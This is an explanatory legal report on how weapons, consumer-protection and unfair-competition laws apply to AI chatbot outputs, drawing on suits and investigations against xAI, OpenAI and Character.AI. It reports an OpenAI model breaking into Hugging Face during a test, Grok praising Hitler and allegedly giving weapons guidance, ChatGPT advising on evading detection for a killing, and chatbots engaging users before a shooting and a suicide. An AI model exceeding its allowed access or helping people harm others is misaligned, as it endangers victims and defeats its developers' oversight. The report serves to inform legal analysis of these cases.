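# How Existing Weapons, Consumer Protection and Unfair Competition Laws Apply to AI Model Outputs

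## Which existing laws are being used against AI outputs, and by whom?

Prosecutors, state attorneys general, bereaved families and dismissed employees in the United States have begun to use laws that predate generative AI, or don't address it, against the companies that build AI models. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he warned that Grok could give users practical guidance on bombs and biological weapons. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on June 9, 2026. Kim argues that what he reported pointed to possible violations of three laws that were not written with AI in mind: a federal explosives statute, a California consumer statute and California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent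 business practices.

A pre-AI statute is a law written without generative AI in mind, whatever its date. Model output is the text, images or code that a generative model produces, or the actions of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out steps on computers rather than only answering. Plaintiffs often cite old and new laws together. Kim's lawyers, for example, also cite a section of the California Government Code that mentions generative AI by name.

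Officials are using older laws for two reasons. First, Congress has given them little else. In September 2026, 25 attorneys general (states' chief legal officers) asked it to create a federal framework for the most advanced models. Second, the older laws are broad. A ban on unfair business practices doesn't list the technologies it covers, so legislators don't have to amend it when a new one arrives. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on that point when he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November. He argued in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the state's prohibitions on harmful and deceptive conduct are not new, even if the technology is.

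### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust these numbers using an enormous body of text until the function predicts well which fragment of text comes next. When a user asks something, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment based on the conversation so far, and the software draws one, usually with some randomness. The software adds that fragment to the conversation and repeats the process, hundreds of times for an answer of a few paragraphs. Because the answers are not written beforehand, a lawyer cannot review them in advance, and the same question can produce different replies.

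People shape AI outputs mostly indirectly. Kim says that at xAI, thousands of workers collected training data through a platform he built, and specialists called AI tutors reviewed outputs and gave feedback for further training. Developers also write standing instructions that accompany users' conversations, and they add safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and stop harmful use. A change at this level can alter many answers at once. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Kim's complaint, xAI blamed bad code, while Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed political bias. Neither explanation involves an employee writing the sentences that users saw.

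Chatbots' answers also change over time. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, the journalist McHugh (2026) describes asking ChatGPT in April how a hired killer might avoid detection and receiving an answer about doorbell cameras and phone location data. In July, the chatbot refused every version of the question. Anyone who wants to prove in court how a model responds to a request therefore needs a dated transcript.

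Company staff do not read most answers. Automated checks scan conversations, and staff review some of those flagged. In one case, McHugh recounts, about a dozen OpenAI employees suggested reporting a Canadian user's messages about gun violence to the police. OpenAI's leadership decided that the messages did not meet its criteria for a report, and in February 2026 the user shot and killed eight people.

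AI outputs fit awkwardly under statutes whose drafters pictured a person choosing the words. A person wrote the instructions in the murder manual *Hit Man*, Paladin Press decided to publish them, and every buyer got the same text. James Perry followed at least 20 of those instructions when he killed three people in 1993, and a representative of the victims' families sued Paladin, which eventually settled. If the advice had come from a chatbot, no one would have written the passage or decided to publish it, and perhaps no other reader would ever have received the same words.

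A criminal ban on teaching someone to make a bomb depends on what the defendant intended, knew or had reason to know. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent and that an AI cannot, for now, have any. A prosecutor would have to find the knowledge or intent among the company's staff, who usually never saw the exchange. This is less of a problem for consumer protection claims about a company's own advertising or safety promises, because people wrote those. Bonta takes this route in part. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Kim likewise argues that xAI misrepresented Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased.

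### Four kinds of legal action

Only a government prosecutor can bring a **criminal charge**. The prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including the defendant's mental state, and a conviction can mean prison for a person or a fine for a company. On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting* (2026) identified the relevant law as the state's rule on principals, which treats a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime as having committed it. Investigators subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, according to Fortune (2026), and a company spokeswoman said that OpenAI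 bore no responsibility. In late September, Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) still described the investigation as one into possible charges.

**Regulator's civil action.** An attorney general can also bring a civil suit, as can the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, under federal law. The regulator generally has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and often does not need to produce a customer who lost money. It can win a court order that changes how the company works, refunds for customers, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties for each violation, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

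Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At California's rate, 10,000 violations by each of the two defendants would cost $50 million, so the total depends heavily on whether a court counts a misleading web page as one violation or as one for each person who read it. Large sums are plausible. In August 2026, a coalition of attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's harm to children, according to the California Attorney General's office.

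**Private suits** are brought by people who were harmed or by their families. These plaintiffs need standing, the right to bring a suit, which usually requires an injury of their own. The position is different for attorneys general, such as Florida's, whose office sues under its consumer statute "in the public interest". Private plaintiffs must usually show, on the balance of probabilities, that the company's conduct or product caused the injury. They can win compensation and sometimes punitive damages, which exist to punish. Most of these suits rest mainly on product liability and negligence, which are largely judge-made law, and add a statute or two. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, one of the seven claims is under the UCL.

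Kim is suing xAI for retaliation. Under the California whistleblower law he invokes, he has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation, and that xAI fired him for it. He does not have to prove that Grok ever gave anyone a bomb recipe or that xAI broke the explosives statute, so a victory for him would settle very little about whether Grok's outputs are lawful. He asks for lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

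### From complaint to ruling or settlement

Each civil suit starts with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's version of the facts and the laws the defendant allegedly broke. The plaintiff's lawyers write it before any witness has been questioned or the defendant has answered, so it proves nothing. Some allegations may have little basis. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegations but does not know them first-hand. No court had tested Kim's allegations when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* appeared, and xAI and its owner, SpaceX, had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

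Both sides may agree on some of the facts in a complaint, though. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI and California disagree about whether the company's testing was unlawful and its assurances were misleading. Boone reported that OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

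The parties may dispute which court should hear a case before they argue about the law. Florida filed its consumer suit against OpenAI in state court on June 1, 2026. OpenAI moved it to federal court (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026), and by September 10 a federal judge had sent it back (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On September 28 the state asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation, lists the matter as under deliberation.

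A lawsuit's first real test is usually the defendant's motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replies that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

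Surviving a motion to dismiss only allows a plaintiff to continue the case. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and perhaps later to trial. If the judge grants the motion, the public may never learn whether the allegations were true.

A ruling is a judge's decision on a particular question, which can be as narrow as which court should hear the case. A settlement ends a suit by agreement, usually for money and without any finding that the defendant broke the law. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, was sued over a 14-year-old's suicide. A judge rejected the company's free-speech defence, which let the claim proceed. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several suits on undisclosed terms, as McHugh reports, so no jury would decide the claim.

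### Who has invoked which law

Officials also apply pressure without suing. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to keep all evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion and wrote that it may have violated consumer protection law. Private plaintiffs started suing earlier. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven suits in November 2025 for teenagers and adults whom chatbots had allegedly harmed.

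| Statute or family of laws | Who has invoked it | Against which behaviour | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal explosives statute (18 U.S.C. § 842(p)) | Devin Kim | Grok's alleged potential to give weapons instructions | Cited in his retaliation suit of June 9, 2026; not a criminal charge | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
| California Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Devin Kim | xAI's alleged assurances that Grok was safe and unbiased | Cited in the same suit | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
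| California Labor Code §§ 98.6 and 1102.5, and the UCL | Devin Kim | His dismissal after safety warnings | Complaint, June 9, 2026 | Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight |
| Florida law on principals to a crime | Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution | ChatGPT's exchanges with the accused university gunman | Investigation and subpoenas, April 2026 | The Capitolist, Fortune |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Florida's attorney general | Alleged deceptive practices and collection of young children's data | Complaint, June 1, 2026; injunction sought September 28 | WQCS, Digital Policy Alert |
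| UCL, with public nuisance | California's attorney general | The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's safety promises | Complaint, November 16, 2026 | California Attorney General's office |
| UCL, with product liability and negligence | Michael Lines | Alleged design defects and missing warnings | Complaint, June 2026 | Tech Justice Law Project |
| Consumer protection laws in general | 15 state attorneys general | The Hugging Face attack | Letter, August 2026 | MLex |
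| Wrongful death, assisted suicide and related claims | Seven sets of plaintiffs in California | ChatGPT's alleged psychological manipulation of users | Complaints, November 2025 | MLex |
| Product liability and related claims | Plaintiffs in three Florida State University shooting suits | ChatGPT's alleged help to the gunman | Motion to dismiss | Law360 |
| Claims over users' mental health crises | Families suing Character.AI | Chatbot conversations before a suicide, among others | Settlement, January 2026 | McHugh |

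This report does not cover copyright, privacy or defamation claims over AI outputs, which have their own statutes and case law. It discusses privacy only when it is the basis for a consumer claim, as in Florida's allegation that ChatGPT collected personal information from children under 13 without checking their age.

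## What do the laws on weapons information forbid?

The explosives statute that Devin Kim cites against xAI, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), is the closest thing in federal law to a ban on bomb recipes, but it does not cover most of them. An author can publish an explanation of how a bomb works without violating it. The statute prohibits giving that explanation in order to help a violent federal crime, or giving it to someone known to be planning one. Most other weapons laws concern materials and devices, and they cover words only when the words amount to assistance, a threat or a plot.

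### Why Congress passed section 842(p)

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed a ban on such instruction that June, and the Senate approved it unanimously. House and Senate negotiators removed the ban from the terrorism bill and told the attorney general to study the problem instead. Joe Biden, then a senator, tried to send the bill back to them but lost the vote 51 to 48.

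In an April 1997 study, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone who wanted bomb-making instructions could easily get them. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications on the subject, and one website listed more than 110 texts.

The Department's lawyers also examined which existing charges prosecutors could use. Conspiracy requires an agreement between the parties. Aiding and abetting requires that the helper want the crime to succeed and that someone commit it. A person who handed out instructions hoping for violence would therefore usually escape both charges if no violence followed, as would a seller who knew that a particular customer was planning a crime but had no wish for it to succeed.

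Senators had spoken of covering people with "good reason to know" of a recipient's plans. The Department was wary of going that far, since an encyclopedia publisher can foresee that some unknown reader will misuse an article on explosives. It supported a ban only if the person giving out the information intends it to help crime or knows that a particular recipient means to use it for crime. Congress adopted this structure in August 1999, but required that the crime be a federal crime of violence. The ban was part of a private bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation, which passed both houses with little comment.

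### Section 842(p), element by element

**Who can violate the ban.** The ban applies to "any person", which the U.S. Code's *Importation, Manufacture, Distribution and Storage of Explosive Materials* (2017) defines to include corporations. A company can therefore be a defendant, but a chatbot cannot, because it is neither a human being nor a company.

**Teaching or distributing.** To commit the offense, a person must teach or demonstrate the making or use of a weapon, or distribute information about its manufacture or use "by any means". The chapter defines "distribute" as to "sell, issue, give, transfer, or otherwise dispose of" something. An electronic file fits that definition well enough, though Congress wrote it with dynamite in mind. The Congressional Research Service thought it clear that the ban covers the internet. The information can relate to manufacture or use "in whole or in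 part", so an incomplete answer may count.

The text does not require the information to be secret, new or even correct. The U.S. Department of Justice has similarly said that someone who gives robbers a bank's blueprint to help them is guilty as an accomplice if they carry out the robbery, even if he copied the blueprint from a textbook. A defendant therefore cannot defeat a charge just by showing that a chatbot repeated what a search engine would have found, though that fact may help show an innocent purpose.

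Section 842(p) uses three weapons definitions from elsewhere in the code. "Explosive" includes fire bombs. "Destructive device" covers bombs, grenades, mines, certain rockets and most guns with a bore above half an inch. "Weapon of mass destruction" adds weapons that work through toxic chemicals, disease organisms, biological toxins or dangerous radiation. A chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen can therefore fall under this section, even though the section looks like an explosives law.

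Section 842(p) does not cover ordinary handguns and rifles or malicious code. *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press, gave instructions for preparing a small rifle and making a silencer. Section 842(p) would not have covered those instructions had it existed then, even though Paladin agreed, for the purposes of an early motion, that it intended criminals to use the book.

Paragraph (2)(A) requires the defendant to act "with the intent" that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. The Justice Department's lawyers read "intent" as a conscious purpose, which a prosecutor cannot infer merely because misuse was foreseeable. They thought such a purpose would be hard to prove against someone who publishes to the world, because most publishers will claim a respectable audience. Evidence of intent might include a criminal purpose stated in a manual, marketing aimed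 at criminals, or a business that depends on unlawful use of what it sells.

Paragraph (2)(B), the knowledge branch, applies to a defendant who teaches or distributes the information "to any person" while "knowing that such person intends" to use it for a federal crime of violence. The defendant need not want any crime to happen. This wording solved a problem that the Department had found in other statutes. When a law requires knowledge of a future result, a prosecutor generally has to show that the defendant thought the result practically certain, which is rarely possible. A recipient's intention already exists when the defendant shares the information, so the defendant can know of it without knowing whether the attack will be carried out.

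Knowledge is still a demanding standard, and suspicion does not meet it. Kim's complaint, from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, refers to users whose violent intentions xAI "knew or had reason to know", which is a looser standard than the statute's.

Section 842(p) requires the planned crime to be a federal crime of violence but does not define that term. The Congressional Research Service looked to definitions elsewhere in the code, which cover offences that have the use or threat of force as an element and felonies that by their nature carry a substantial risk of force. The Supreme Court has since found the substantial-risk wording unconstitutionally vague, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) and *United States v. Davis* (2019). A prosecutor is therefore safer with a planned crime that has force among its elements, such as the murder of a federal officer. A plan that would break only state law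 is not enough. The section can apply even if nobody carries out the plan.

**The penalty** is up to 20 years in prison, with a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation.

### What prosecutors have proved

Sherman Austin ran an anarchist website, raisethefist.com, that carried or linked to bomb-making instructions. According to the legal news service Out-Law, he said he had not written the guide on his site, but the offence doesn't require authorship, and distributing the guide was enough. He pleaded guilty under the intent branch, according to CounterPunch's sympathetic account, *The Strange and Tragic Case of Sherman Martin Austin* (2003). HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003) reports that he admitted posting the links so that people could build bombs and use them at demonstrations against trade, and this admission established the required mental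 state. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, more than the prosecutor had recommended. Austin's site was open to anyone, and the government did not need to identify a reader who planned an attack.

On September 20, 2019, Jarrett Smith, an infantry soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, sent specific instructions for an explosive device and a recipe for improvised napalm to one person, who was working undercover for the FBI, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas' *Former Fort Riley Soldier Sentenced For Distributing Info on Napalm, IEDs* (2020). Military Times' *Infantryman arrested for allegedly offering bomb making instructions to target politicians* (2019) reported that the Justice Department alleged he knew the material could be used against politicians, and that only some of it would have produced a working device. On arrest, he admitted that he routinely gave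 such instructions in online chat rooms. He pleaded guilty to two counts and was sentenced to 30 months.

Austin and Smith both pleaded guilty, so their cases did little to test the statute. It was tested more fully at the trial of Christopher Arthur, who sold tactical manuals and training through a North Carolina company, Tackleberry Solutions. After a fatal incident involving one of his customers, FBI agents searched the customer's home and found 14 live pipe bombs identical to those in Arthur's manuals. The FBI then sent an informant, known as "Buckshot", to ask Arthur for training. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Arthur* (2025), Buckshot told Arthur that federal firearms agents had been to his house, that they would probably return and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent the next three hours explaining how to defend the house with explosives, and showed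 Buckshot how to make a detonator. The jury was given a recording of the meeting and convicted Arthur under the knowledge branch. The judge sentenced him to 20 years on that count and 25 years in all.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the knowledge branch against a free-speech challenge by two votes to one. *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction* (Daley, 2025) reports the dissenting judge's worry that the ruling could chill speech. Five weeks later, a different panel (Fourth Circuit, 2026) vacated the convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, who had also been prosecuted for speech.

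The majority's account of knowledge matters most for chatbots. The teacher must have the knowledge while teaching, and it must concern a specific person. In the judges' example, an author sends a bomb-making book to ten people, and one of them then writes back to announce an attack. The author has committed no offence under the knowledge branch, because he finished teaching before he learned of the plan. The judges also thought, without deciding, that the intent branch fits information broadcast to the world more naturally.

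A chatbot writes a new answer to each message, so if a user announces an attack partway through a conversation, every later answer comes after the announcement. The timing requirement that protects the book's author would not protect whoever is responsible for those later answers, if someone at the company has the necessary knowledge.

Smith's correspondent and Arthur's pupil were both working for the FBI, so neither was planning a real attack. It is fair to ask how a defendant can "know" of an intention that the other person is only pretending to have, but Arthur did not raise that question. He argued that the statute was too broad on its face and that the judge had misapplied a sentencing rule.

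Prosecutors also combine charges for distributing weapons instructions with other charges. In May 2026 a judge in Brooklyn sentenced Michail Chkhikvishvili, a leader of an extremist group called Maniac Murder Cult, to 15 years for soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin, a biological toxin. He had recruited others to commit violence, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* (2026). That recruiting makes it hard to claim that he shared the instructions for an innocent purpose.

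### Other weapons statutes

Of the remaining federal laws, section 2339A of title 18, on material support for terrorism, is the most likely to cover words alone. It forbids providing "material support or resources" while knowing or intending that they will be used for a listed crime, including the biological, chemical and mass-destruction offences below. In 1997 the U.S. Department of Justice doubted that a manual would qualify, but thought that a physical demonstration, or a sale to someone who professed to be planning a crime, might count as "training". Congress has since widened the definition to include intangible property and expert advice, so a written answer to one person now fits fairly easily. The mental state is harder to establish, because the defendant must know or intend that the support will be used for a listed crime, and knowing only that the recipient has a plan is not enough.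 A leader of the Terrorgram Collective was sentenced to 30 years in prison in December 2025 for crimes that included conspiring to provide material support, according to the Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* (2025).

Section 229 forbids making, acquiring, possessing or using chemical weapons. It also forbids knowingly assisting anyone, "in any manner", to do so. Advice can be assistance, so words alone may violate the section if the adviser knows what the advice is for.

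Section 175 covers biological weapons. Its assistance clause applies only to helping a foreign state or an organisation to develop, produce or acquire a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. For advice to a lone individual, a prosecutor would have to use section 842(p) or general rules on conspiracy and aiding and abetting.

Section 2332a punishes people who use a weapon of mass destruction, or who threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. Words alone can violate it if they are a threat or part of a conspiracy, but giving out information is not an offence under it. It matters for chatbots mainly because section 842(p) uses its definition of a weapon of mass destruction.

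California's offences follow the same pattern. Penal Code section 11418 covers possessing, making, transferring and using weapons of mass destruction, and section 11418.5 covers threats to use them. Neither forbids instruction as such. A person who advises and encourages a crime can be guilty of it under the state's general accomplice rules, but only if someone commits or attempts it.

An older federal statute, section 231(a)(1), does cover ordinary firearms. The statute makes it a crime to teach the use of firearms or explosives for a civil disorder, and its text extends to a teacher who has "reason to know" of that purpose. Two appeals courts read that phrase narrowly to avoid constitutional problems, and one of them required actual intent or knowledge. A civil disorder must also involve a violent gathering of at least three people, so the statute does not cover teaching someone who plans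 to attack alone.

### Export controls and published information

Export controls can make a disclosure unlawful even if nobody means any harm. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about weapons and other military equipment. Under both, sending controlled information abroad or disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States, even just in words, is an export that may need a licence. A company can owe civil penalties without knowing it broke the rules, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

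Both sets of regulations exclude published information, which broadly means material the public can already get from bookshops, libraries or open websites. This exception covers much of what a chatbot says, because developers train models largely on public text. But officials wrote it with documents in mind, and a model can combine public fragments into a design that nobody has published. Sending that design to one user in a private reply does not publish it, but it is unclear whether the design would count as published because each of its parts already was.

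Posting information openly does not always avoid the problem either. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for 3D-printed guns while it considered whether posting them had exported technical data without approval. The first person to put controlled military data online may therefore face more legal risk than someone who repeats it later.

### The British approach

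In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has included viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the defendant must know what kind of information he has, and that the information must by its nature call for an explanation. A defendant with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is not guilty, and once he produces evidence of one the prosecution must disprove it.

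An American can own a bomb manual out of curiosity without breaking section 842(p). A British user who asks a chatbot for similar material and saves the answer would need a reasonable excuse under the Terrorism Act 2000, and curiosity may not be one. Section 54 of that Act bans providing instruction in making or using explosives, firearms and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, with a defence for people whose purpose had nothing to do with terrorism.

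Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in January 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences, and that it was hard to identify a person legally responsible for a chatbot's statements encouraging terrorism. He had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, one of which posed as a senior leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot gives instructions. British law can punish a user who keeps them, but it is doubtful whether any person legally counts as having supplied them.

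### The same answer in three settings

Suppose a chemist writes one page on how to make an explosive. She gives the same page to a curious student, then to a man who has told her he will bomb a federal courthouse with people inside, and finally posts it on an open website. The example uses a human author so that there is no doubt about whose state of mind matters.

| Law | Curious student | Man who has announced an attack | Open website |
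|---|---|---|---|
| Section 842(p), intent branch | No offence, unless she wants it used for violence | Offence only if she wants to help the attack | Offence only if she posts it to help violent federal crimes |
| Section 842(p), knowledge branch | No offence | Offence, if she knows he means it | No offence, because she knows of no particular reader's plan |
| Section 2339A, material support | No offence | Probably an offence, if she knows he will use the page for a listed crime | Offence only if she intends it to serve a listed crime |
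| Export controls | Possible breach if the student is foreign and the page contains controlled, unpublished information | The same test, whatever his plans | Depends on which regulations apply and whether the information was already public |
| UK Terrorism Act, section 58 | The student needs a reasonable excuse | The man commits an offence | Readers who knowingly open or save the page need a reasonable excuse |

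Under section 842(p), sharing the same information can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the person sharing it intends or knows about the recipient's plans. A safeguard that checks only the subject of a request would refuse a student's lawful question. It might also answer an innocuous-looking question from a user who had announced an attack ten messages earlier. That answer could violate the section, which covers information about even part of a weapon's manufacture or use.

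The chemist's three settings are also easier to tell apart than a chatbot's. Each reply goes to one user, who may have described his plans, so it resembles Arthur's three hours with Buckshot. But the company released the model to everyone before any of those users typed a word, much as Austin put up his website. A prosecutor who treats the reply as the act of distribution must prove what somebody knew about that user, while one who treats the release as the act must prove that the company wanted to help violent crime, and evidence of that is very unlikely to be in its files.

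## Can an AI company know or intend what a user plans?

Under current law, an AI company can know what a user is planning, but almost always only if an employee has read the conversation, and employees read very few. This is the main reason section 842(p) (the federal ban on weapons instruction) and the general rules on helping criminals are so hard to use against chatbot makers. Court cases over two mass shootings have raised the question. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have read the chats of the man accused of shooting seven people at Florida State University in 2025. In the case from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI staff read the killer's messages about eight months before she attacked and disagreed about whether to call the police.

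### Intent, knowledge, wilful blindness and "reason to know"

A defendant violates section 842(p) only if he intends to aid a violent federal crime or knows that a particular person is planning one. A developer who only expects that one of its millions of users will misuse the product has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

If a reviewer at an AI company reads a message in which a user says he will attack a named school on a given date, the reviewer knows of the plan, even if appalled by it. If the message might be a scene from a short story, the reviewer only suspects a plan.

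Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that employs too few reviewers probably does not meet that test. Executives who told staff to stop opening flagged chats, for fear of what they would have to report, would come much closer to meeting it. Even they might not be liable under section 842(p) if they believed only that some unidentified user was plotting something harmful.

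"Reason to know" is a looser standard. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that American courts often follow, says that people have reason to know a fact when they hold information from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if they did not infer it themselves. "Should know" goes further, because it can include a duty to investigate. Negligent entrustment, a civil claim, makes someone who hands over a car or a gun liable if he knew or had reason to know that the recipient would probably hurt someone with it. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) listed negligent entrustment first among her six claims.

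### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A corporation has no mind, so courts attribute to it the knowledge and intent of its employees. The Supreme Court accepted this for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A company is responsible for what its employees, even junior ones, do and intend within their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. If a junior safety reviewer learns that a user is planning an attack, courts will generally treat the company as knowing it too, because learning such things is the reviewer's job.

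Courts disagree about whether a company knows something when its employees each know only part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different bank employees knew, so that the bank could not escape a duty to report large cash withdrawals by dividing up the work. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case, another appeals court refused to infer a guilty state of mind by combining innocent pieces of information held by people who might never have spoken to each other.

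A chatbot company may not have even partial knowledge of a user's plans, because the conversation sits on a server where nobody has read it. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) helps the company. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not show that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. Unread chat logs are much like the newspaper's unread files, though a judge in a criminal case would not have to follow *Sullivan*, a libel case with a strong free-speech element.

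### Can software know something on a company's behalf?

Software at an AI company can register a user's plan in two ways. The model processes the user's message and writes a reply. A classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of danger, may also flag the chat and block it, ban the account or queue the chat for human review. Whether the company knew of the plan is hardest to decide when a chat is flagged but no person reviews it in time.

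The conventional answer is that neither the reply nor the flag counts as the company's knowledge. A company learns things through its agents, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Singapore's highest court reasoned similarly in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Two traders' software had made a deal at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the side that benefited knew of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended. On that approach, an AI developer knows nothing about a particular user's plan, because it finished its work before the user typed anything. The law professor Eugene Volokh also focuses on what people know in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), on chatbots that defame. He argues that a company can acquire the necessary knowledge once somebody tells it about a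 specific false output and it does nothing.

False alarms are also a reason not to treat a flag as knowledge. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve a real plan for violence. If its classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one flag in a thousand is real. It would be odd to say that the company "knows" of a plan whenever its classifier flags a conversation. Such a rule would also give companies a reason to scan less.

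Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should treat some algorithms as part of a corporation's mind. Companies increasingly give algorithms work that employees used to do, so if the law looks only for guilty employees, a company can avoid liability by automating. His argument has some force for chatbots. If a helpline employee had answered the Florida gunman's questions, the company would have known whatever she knew.

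Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This is a sensible way to design a civil claim, but it does little to help a prosecutor who must prove that a defendant acted knowingly.

In the related area of police searches, American judges have split over automated flags that no employee has reviewed. In two cases, Google's software matched email attachments to known images of child abuse and reported them, though no employee had opened the files. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court thought the match so reliable that a detective who opened the files without a warrant learned almost nothing new. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court disagreed, partly because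 nobody at Google had looked at them. A match with a known image is also far more certain than a guess about what a user intends. A criminal court would therefore most likely decide that an unreviewed flag is not knowledge. A plaintiff would have a much better argument under a "reason to know" standard, because the company held the information and its own software had marked it as alarming.

### Florida State University

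Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of killing two people and wounding five on his university's campus on April 17, 2025. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, describes hundreds of chats over several months in which Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely and depressed and asked about suicide. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings, and asked about firearms, media coverage of shootings and the campus's daily routine. On the day of the attack, Joshi says, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and what would happen to the gunman. ChatGPT treated most of these as ordinary questions, though it advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him the suicide hotline.

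Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never escalated these conversations for human review. If she is right, no OpenAI employee knew about Ikner before the shooting, which makes any claim that requires knowledge harder to prove. She also doesn't quote a message in which he said he would attack anyone. She argues that the chats, taken together, "would have led any thinking human" to see an attack coming. She adds that ChatGPT could connect one chat with another, citing a time it recalled that he had recently become a Christian.

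Joshi's lawyers chose claims that suit an argument about reason to know. In the negligent entrustment count, they plead "actual or constructive knowledge". Constructive knowledge means that the law treats a party as knowing something because it ought to have known it. Most of the other counts against OpenAI concern negligence or a defective product. None is for aiding and abetting, although Joshi says the conversations amounted to "co-conspiring".

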